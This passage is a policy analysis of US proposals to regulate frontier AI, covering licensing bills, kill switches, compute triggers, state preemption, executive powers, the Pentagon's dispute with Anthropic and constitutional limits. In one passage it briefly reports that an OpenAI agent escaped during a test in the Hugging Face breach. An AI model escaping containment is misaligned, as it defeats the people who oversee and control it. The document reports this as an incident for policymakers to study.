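The SAFE AI Act goes furthest into the development process. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

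The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or what goes into building its models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The only other bill that intervenes this early in development is an outright prohibition.

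*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents a separate emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act has a similar but less obvious delay. Commerce gets 180 days to write the rules for assessors and must then license one. Very large developers have a year after that to hire an assessor.

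Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would create a true licence. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. A company that kept a model in-house would not need approval, so for a model that is helping to build its successor, the approval would come late.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would apply at an even later stage. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials,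 could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but the bill's definitions don't fit that breach well. They cover only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing, whereas the OpenAI agent used an unreleased model and escaped during a test.

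Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar describing the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban covers every stage, including internal use, and does not require a finding that disaster is near. It would be hard to enforce because a prosecutor would have to prove that a model is uncontrollable or would become so, preferably before the model is finished.

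On November 30, Amodei proposed something between a licence and a ban. Common Dreams reports that he would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and let the government block models that fail independent tests. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. This would regulate the use that worries him most without requiring a definition of superintelligence.

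### What should trigger a duty

Lawmakers need to decide which companies and models a rule covers before they know which ones are dangerous. They have used three kinds of criteria, often in combination.

Compute is the most practical of them early on. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and can't easily run 10²⁶ operations by accident. The threshold also excludes universities and small companies. But as algorithms improve, equally capable models need less compute and can fall below any fixed threshold. On the estimates given earlier, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations on the day a law passes would need about 2 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ a year later, when the FRONTIER Act's framework duties would begin.

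The July bill makes this worse. It requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms when reviewing the threshold, but only allows it to be raised. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Revenue and spending identify companies that can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the FRONTIER Act's focus on heavy investors as a way to let smaller innovators build technology without unnecessary red tape. But the bill requires both high revenue and high spending, so a research company that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would count only as an ordinary frontier developer. If it never released a model, it would owe the government incident reports and little else until the Secretary issued an emergency order. California has the same gap, since a developer there needs $500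 million in revenue to count as large.

The Kill Switch Act applies only if training a system cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly launched system has no revenue from the previous year, so unless regulators treat it as a continuation of the old product, the most capable model on the market could fall outside the law for its first months.

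A capability trigger applies the law to models that can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A regulator can test for that ability regardless of how much the model cost to train. But the test requires an existing model, and companies would have an incentive not to test thoroughly. Capability tests therefore work best when required before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, and are least suited to deciding whether to forbid a training run.

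None of the triggers covers small-scale research on algorithms. The compute threshold applies to a single model, so a laboratory could run 10,000 experiments of 10²² operations each, 10²⁶ in total, without crossing it. If one of the experiments showed how to train a frontier model for a tenth of the cost, no law would require the laboratory to tell anyone. Lowering the threshold to 10²² would cover the experiments but also many harmless projects, since 10²² operations is only five times what it took to train GPT-2 in 2019.

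The bills on self-improvement would instead monitor the activity itself. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act that would have CAISI track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Together with Trahan's proposed audits and the SAFE draft's limits on inputs, this monitoring could reveal research at the leading companies that a count of operations misses. It would be much less useful against a small group that published a dangerous method without having trained a frontier model. Reaching that group would mean regulating ideas, which raises First Amendment problems.

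### One federal rule or many state ones

Congress can override state law (preemption), and disagreement over whether it should do so has held up federal legislation. In 2025 Obernolte supported a moratorium that the legal research group LawAI said would have replaced state AI laws "with essentially nothing", but Congress did not enact it. In December 2025 President Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order.

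*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order also threatened states' federal funding, including broadband grants. Governors of both parties objected. Florida's Ron DeSantis said that an executive order "can't block states", and he was right that the order by itself repealed no state laws. By June 2026 the push had stalled in the courts, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

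That month Obernolte and Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act in a 269-page draft. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build models. In return, the largest developers would face federal audits and fines. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

In July, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It also dropped the three-year limit. Within those subjects, states could not adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, even though the word "new" might seem to spare California's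 SB 53. A state law that only banned a training method might survive, because it falls outside those subjects.

The timing would have favoured developers, because the preemption clause has no delayed start while the federal framework duties begin a year after enactment. For much of that year, developers might have had no legal duty to have safety frameworks.

The best argument for a single federal rule is that a frontier model is a national product. A developer can't sensibly train one version for California and another for Ohio, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Only the federal government has the intelligence agencies to judge whether a model would help a foreign power build a weapon. If several states could order changes to the same training run, their orders might conflict. Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor,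 warned of a fifty-state patchwork, and Trump added that it would hold the country back against China.

For now, the patchwork of state laws consists of a few similar ones, and a company that spends billions on chips can manage two deadlines for reporting an incident. The main argument for state regulation is that states have acted while Congress has not. Several of the leading developers also have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them directly. A state can correct a bad law faster than Congress can, and other states can see how a law works before copying it.

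The two positions are compatible if federal law sets a minimum and states may add to it. Congress has been moving toward this approach. The proposal in Trahan's November 19 summary would keep more protective state laws and preempt weaker ones. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act a floor and not a ceiling, and Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants room for Utah's own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would still override them on some subjects. A federal minimum leaves part of the federal argument unanswered, because companies would still have to satisfy the strictest state.

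### Where the bills stood on December 5, 2026

None of the federal bills had become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that H.R. 9925 had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and that the House referred it to two committees on July 23. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Trahan released her revision without him, although she said they were still talking. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted to pass it before the session ended. The MONITOR Act was two days old, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to start again.

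The next Congress will be more open to binding AI regulation. Lau and colleagues estimate that the incoming Democratic majorities will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With 56 senators, Democrats would be 4 votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need. Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Senate Republicans and about 31 House Republicans would have to vote against him.

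In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a strong bill will be hard to pass. He sees better odds for whistleblower protections, incident reports to Congress and kill switches, or for AI measures attached to must-pass bills. Most of these would let the government learn about a dangerous model or act after an incident, but they would not give anyone the power to block a training run before it starts.

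## What a government can do without a new law

A president can act without waiting for Congress. Federal law already contains powers written for war production, sanctions, government purchasing and consumer fraud, and officials can use some of them against an AI developer within days. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock et al., 2024) examines whether the US government could use such powers to track and license the making and spread of frontier models. It concludes that the government could not, though several of the powers would allow part of this. The table leaves out export controls.

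| Power | Trigger | What the government can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president judges that "national defense" requires it, a term Congress has repeatedly widened | Demand information, put its own orders first, allocate materials and facilities | Little precedent for holding an industry back |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared national emergency that comes largely from abroad | Investigate, regulate or block dealings with a foreign country or national | Purely domestic activity, personal communications, "informational materials" |
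| Funding conditions | A company or university takes federal money | Set terms, such as a safety review before release | Recipients can turn the money down |
| Supply-chain exclusion | A finding that a supplier is a risk to sensitive systems | Keep the supplier out of those purchases | The supplier's own research and private sales |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | An "unfair or deceptive" commercial practice | Sue, and settle on terms such as audits | Case by case, and built around harm to consumers |

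### War production powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 used one of the act's milder parts, section 705, to have the Commerce Department require AI developers to report on their training runs, on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of safety tests. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Critics objected that the act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this argument weak but agreed that an open-ended reporting duty in peacetime was unusual.

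The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department then abandoned its proposed rule on regular reports. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

Title I of the act is much stronger. In theory, the government could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order a careless developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. Bullock and colleagues call such uses unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the separate power to prioritise orders, but they did so to increase the supply of masks and ventilators, not to restrict an industry.

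Section 708 may matter more to anyone who wants a slowdown. It lets the president approve a voluntary agreement between companies, which gives those that carry it out a defence against antitrust claims. Without that approval, companies that agree among themselves to hold back risk an antitrust suit, which is probably part of what Amodei had in mind when he said that coordination needs government support. Bullock and colleagues list an agreed pace for the growth of training runs among the possible uses. But the president must be willing to approve the agreement, and Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown within two days.

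### Foreign dealings, federal money and consumers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual basis for American sanctions. A president could use it to make developers pass a safety evaluation before they sell access to a model abroad. For a company with customers all over the world, this would come close to a licensing requirement. The Biden administration proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any whose training run could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts. Like export law, the act also does not cover a purely domestic training run.

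Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the nearest thing to an off switch for AI. In a war or national emergency, it lets the US president close or take over devices that emit radio-frequency energy and could serve as navigational aids. The government could argue that this covers the computers in a data centre. No president has used the section, and Bullock and colleagues think it unlikely that one would use it for AI.

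Conditions on government spending are a more ordinary tool. The president can attach them to federal contracts by executive order if they have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, and courts apply that test leniently. Conditions on grants usually need authorization from Congress. A contract clause could forbid suppliers to publish an advanced model that had not passed a review, or even to do business with companies that skipped the review. Bullock and colleagues expect courts to uphold such a clause.

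The leading developers have plenty of private customers and could refuse such terms. University laboratories depend more on public grants, so grant conditions could reach some of the small-scale research on algorithms that compute thresholds miss. According to GovAI, though, the government has little say over projects funded by National Science Foundation grants and a great deal over classified work for the Pentagon's research agency.

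The FTC can sue over a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it, so it can act before anyone is hurt. Its data-security settlements have required outside audits, and several have made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. Similar terms could restrain a developer that releases models carelessly. They are poorly suited to models used only inside a company, because there are no customers to mislead. The FTC also has little experience with weapons or national security.

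### How the Pentagon blacklisted a developer

The most forceful use of these powers against an AI company so far was meant to remove limits on a model. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

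According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

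Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes. The grounds, set out in a four-page memorandum, were that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

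Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model after handing it over. The statute also did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. Officials had also kept negotiating, and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of them wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

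On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In the majority's view, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the department could reasonably fear that it would refuse one the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not extend to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

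The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

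If the ruling stands, the government can hold a developer's safety restrictions against it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with an agency's plans. Even at its harshest, though, the blacklist was not aimed at Anthropic's research. A developer that loses government business loses revenue and customers but keeps its chips, weights and staff. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, five weeks after the designation, and was discussing it with White House officials ten days later.

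### The June order

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to show the government their most capable models before release, but does not require it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump put off signing a broader version on May 21, apparently after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests, and its director consults other officials before deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models. The review is tied to release,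 however, so a developer may already have been using the model in-house for months.

Lawyers quickly began to treat the review as something to plan for. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. That same month, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, which showed developers that the government had harsher options.

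### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Both companies own a large share of the world's AI chips.

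Each signatory promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

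The Accord applies during training, earlier than the June review does, but it is looser. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can choose its own auditor and design the controls that the auditor examines.

The deadlines came from a meeting on December 3, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

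The Accord does not penalise a company that misses a date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. But if a company advertised an outside audit that never took place, the FTC could argue under existing law that the company had deceived its customers. The Accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could take up that question. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February.

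### When a voluntary promise is compulsory

A promise is compulsory in effect when the government can make refusing it more expensive than keeping it. Suppose an outside audit costs a developer $10 million a year and exclusion from government business would cost it $2 billion. The audit is worth paying for if refusal would raise the chance of exclusion by more than half a percentage point. These figures are invented, but Anthropic also estimated its possible losses in the billions, and after February a cautious board could easily conclude that refusal would raise the chance by more than that.

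By this test the June review is more compulsory than the Accord. The NSA belongs to the department that blacklisted Anthropic, and a developer that turned it away would be refusing an important customer. For now, developers risk less by defecting from the Accord, because the president who would have to punish them has said he wants companies to regulate themselves.

Informal pressure is fast. Hegseth's ultimatum had a three-day deadline, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a dangerous training run were under way, that difference could determine whether the government acted in time.

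When a government acts without a new law, officials need not explain themselves. A statute sets out what triggers a company's duty, and a judge can check whether its terms were met. If a company gives in to a threat, there is no order for a judge to review. Anthropic could sue only because it refused and the government went ahead. Officials can also use the same pressure to seek more safeguards or fewer, depending on who is in office. Measures taken without a new law are also easy to undo, and the October 2023 order lasted only about 15 months.

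### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock, writing in April 2026, took the Anthropic dispute as a warning against wider emergency powers, because an official who can cut off a dangerous developer overnight can do the same to a critic. They want the government to avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on its ability to regulate well later, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing, security standards for laboratories and, above all, expert staff.

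Winter and Bullock distrust early rules because governments predict technology badly. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Expertise is useful however the technology turns out, but it takes years to build. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

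The main problem with the plan is that it takes years, and a government that has only been preparing will not be ready if the danger arrives in months. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents came five months after the essay and looked only 6 to 12 months ahead. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and grave risks are appearing, but someone in government would have to recognise that moment while there was still time to legislate.

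Strict rules passed today would face the same shortage of people. A licensing office without skilled testers would have to approve or block models while knowing little about what they can do, so hiring and reporting need to start early under either plan. It is harder to decide whether Congress should also create, in advance, a power to stop training. Winter and Bullock favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a set condition occurs. Congress could write the power this way, so that it applied only after a model had shown a specified dangerous ability in testing. The power would then exist before it was needed, and a court could check the test results. But a president might declare the condition met on evidence as thin as the Pentagon's four-page memorandum, and months could pass before a judge ruled on it.

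## Constitutional limits on restricting research

A judge reviewing an order to stop AI research would have to consider the Constitution as well as the statute behind the order. Much would depend on what the government was trying to restrict, because a licence for training runs regulates conduct, while a law that classifies research findings restricts speech. A ban on publishing weights is harder to categorise, because lawyers disagree about whether a file of numbers that nobody can read is speech or a machine. Any of these laws could also reduce the value of a company's property.

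The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or text produced by a language model is speech. Predictions about how courts would treat restrictions on AI research therefore rest largely on lower-court rulings about publishing hydrogen bomb information and encryption software.

### How courts test a law

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. The more directly a law targets what people say, the stronger the justification judges demand from the government. Lawyers call these degrees of strictness "levels of scrutiny."

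A city's ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral because it applies whatever people broadcast. If the city banned only loudspeaker broadcasts about a war, the rule would be content-based, and judges would presume it unconstitutional.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary business regulation | A legitimate aim and a reasonable link to it |
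| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral limits on speech, and rules on conduct that is partly expressive | An important aim, and a burden on speech not much greater than the aim requires |
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based limits on speech | A compelling aim and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it |
| National security test for prior restraint | An order against a particular publication | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

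A prior restraint stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts rarely allow one. The test in the last row comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Only two justices signed the opinion containing the test, but lower courts have relied on it since.

### The hydrogen bomb article

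The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, which it calls "restricted data", as secret from its creation until the government declassifies it. This "born secret" rule applies even to information that a private citizen works out from public sources. Disclosing restricted data is illegal if the person has reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

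The main test of this rule against the press is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

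Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement with Morland's help. But he found that the article contained ideas missing from the public literature, and that it could help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner by steering it past "blind alleys". He considered the Pentagon Papers different because they were history, their publication threatened little more than embarrassment, and no specific statute forbade it. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He proposed mediation and then, on the same day, forbade publication of the restricted parts.

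No higher court ruled on the trial judge's decision. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the secret. The Progressive ran the article that November.

Warren's reasoning would help a government that wanted to suppress a new way of training AI, since he treated publishing a faster route to the hydrogen bomb as immediate and irreparable harm. But he was a single trial judge applying a nuclear statute, and Congress has passed no such statute for AI. Nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, either. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* says a scheme to classify AI research would probably create classic prior restraints, and finds no clear precedent for a restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. It recommends that Congress avoid blanket bans and restrict only research that poses a direct,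 immediate and irreparable threat.

That paper dates from 2025 and could cite no demonstration of AI's destructive power. The Hugging Face breach has since given the government a more concrete example, though it was far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb.

### The encryption cases

Computer code explains an idea to people and also makes a machine do something. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the paper or the code, though it later exempted the paper. Under the rules that the Commerce Department took over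 in 1996, posting encryption source code on the internet generally counted as an export.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority found that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that this would not entitle officials to license speech.

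A licensing scheme for speech can still be constitutional if it meets the conditions in Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review a refusal quickly. The censor must also go to court and prove the case for suppression, although judges disagree about whether this condition always applies. The encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide but let them refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision. The rules also set no clear criteria beyond national security and foreign policy interests.

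The majority called its holding narrow. It did not find that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought that even source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges, so it is not binding precedent.

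In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. Three months later the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about an Ohio law professor who wanted to put encryption code on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met this standard, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

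Junger still binds federal trial judges in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Several leading AI developers are in California, where judges may find the withdrawn Bernstein opinion persuasive but need not follow it. Neither case shows how a court would treat software that the government could prove dangerous, since the government in Bernstein did not argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security.

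### Are model weights speech?

People who think the First Amendment protects publishing model weights start from the encryption cases. Open-weight developers publish weights as cryptographers publish code, and other researchers study and modify them. The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, including foreign propaganda. A Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity, or "pure speech", and that limits on them should face strict scrutiny, though it accepts that governments may regulate AI systems. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* goes much further and concludes that almost all AI regulation is illegal because AI output is speech, but it predicts that the Supreme Court will side with the government. A commenter on the post pointed out that most proposed rules cover conduct such as safety testing.

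Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* develops this view in defending California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. A training run, not a person, produces the weights, and nobody can read them. The Supreme Court decides whether conduct is expressive by asking whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether an audience would probably understand it. On this view, weights fail both parts of the test. The article adds that a safety rule could be valid even if no developer could yet satisfy it, just as a state can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even though the ban also stops protesters from burning effigies.

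Most of these writers find the machine argument stronger, but unreadability alone does not settle the question. A digital photograph is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, and the First Amendment clearly protects it. The better distinction is that a photographer chose the picture, while a model's developer did not choose what the model will tell each user. Salib concludes from this that AI outputs are not protected speech, but that courts should still review rules on AI under the weaker standard they apply to rules on loudspeakers and other tools for speaking.

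On that view, a ban on publishing weights that can help someone build a biological weapon would face intermediate scrutiny and would probably survive, but a ban on models that criticise the president would not. However, regulators test for biological danger by reading what a model writes, so a judge could call even the safety rule content-based and apply strict scrutiny. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that such a rule might still pass. It relies on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. The comparison is imperfect because the ban in Holder covered help given to particular groups and left people free to speak independently, whereas publishing weights is closer to addressing the general public.

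Congress need not wait for an answer on whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear but would build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, had similarly told the Commerce Department that the department might need to tailor rules on open models to the First Amendment.

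The Freedman conditions are an obvious source of such protections. Applied to model weights, they would require published criteria, a firm deadline and prompt review by a judge, with the government having to prove the danger. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could publish, and the weights, unlike a film, could not be recalled. An agency without enough skilled testers might therefore refuse licences to be safe, and then lose in court.

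### Licensing a training run

A training run communicates nothing to anyone, so requiring a licence for it is easier to defend. A developer could reply that the government may not avoid the First Amendment by regulating the materials used to produce speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few newspapers, and a training licence would also fall on only a few companies. Still, a threshold based on compute does not depend on anyone's opinions, and preventing mass casualties is a more important aim than raising revenue. The government would probably win under rational basis or intermediate scrutiny.

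The state's position would weaken if approval depended on the values a developer gives its model. Some developers set out these values in a document, sometimes called a constitution. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the content of such documents raises First Amendment problems. Reporting duties raise a related problem, since the amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe California as an early test case.

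The larger risk for a training licence is a due process challenge. Due process requires the government to act fairly before it takes away someone's liberty or property, which usually means giving notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. Judges weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and what extra safeguards would cost the government. In Bell v. Burson (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault.

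Due process protects a company's property only if the company already has a legal interest in it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* doubts that courts would recognise a property interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, but notes that money already spent on preparing a training run might complicate this. It advises Congress to define when a developer's rights begin and to let licences expire, so that no one acquires a permanent entitlement. In an emergency the government may act first and hold the hearing later, as courts have allowed when officials seized diseased food. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders roughly follow this pattern, so courts are unlikely to strike them down on due process grounds, although a 45-day wait for ordinary court review would be more vulnerable to challenge if the order blocked protected speech.

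The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rule can count as a taking if it destroys enough of the property's value. A claim for compensation would be hard to win, because a company barred from training a particular model can still rent out its chips, and a company barred from publishing a model's weights can still sell access to the model. A permanent ban on any use of a finished model would give its owner a better case.

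### Why old statutes are weak foundations

For forty years, if a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this practice in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

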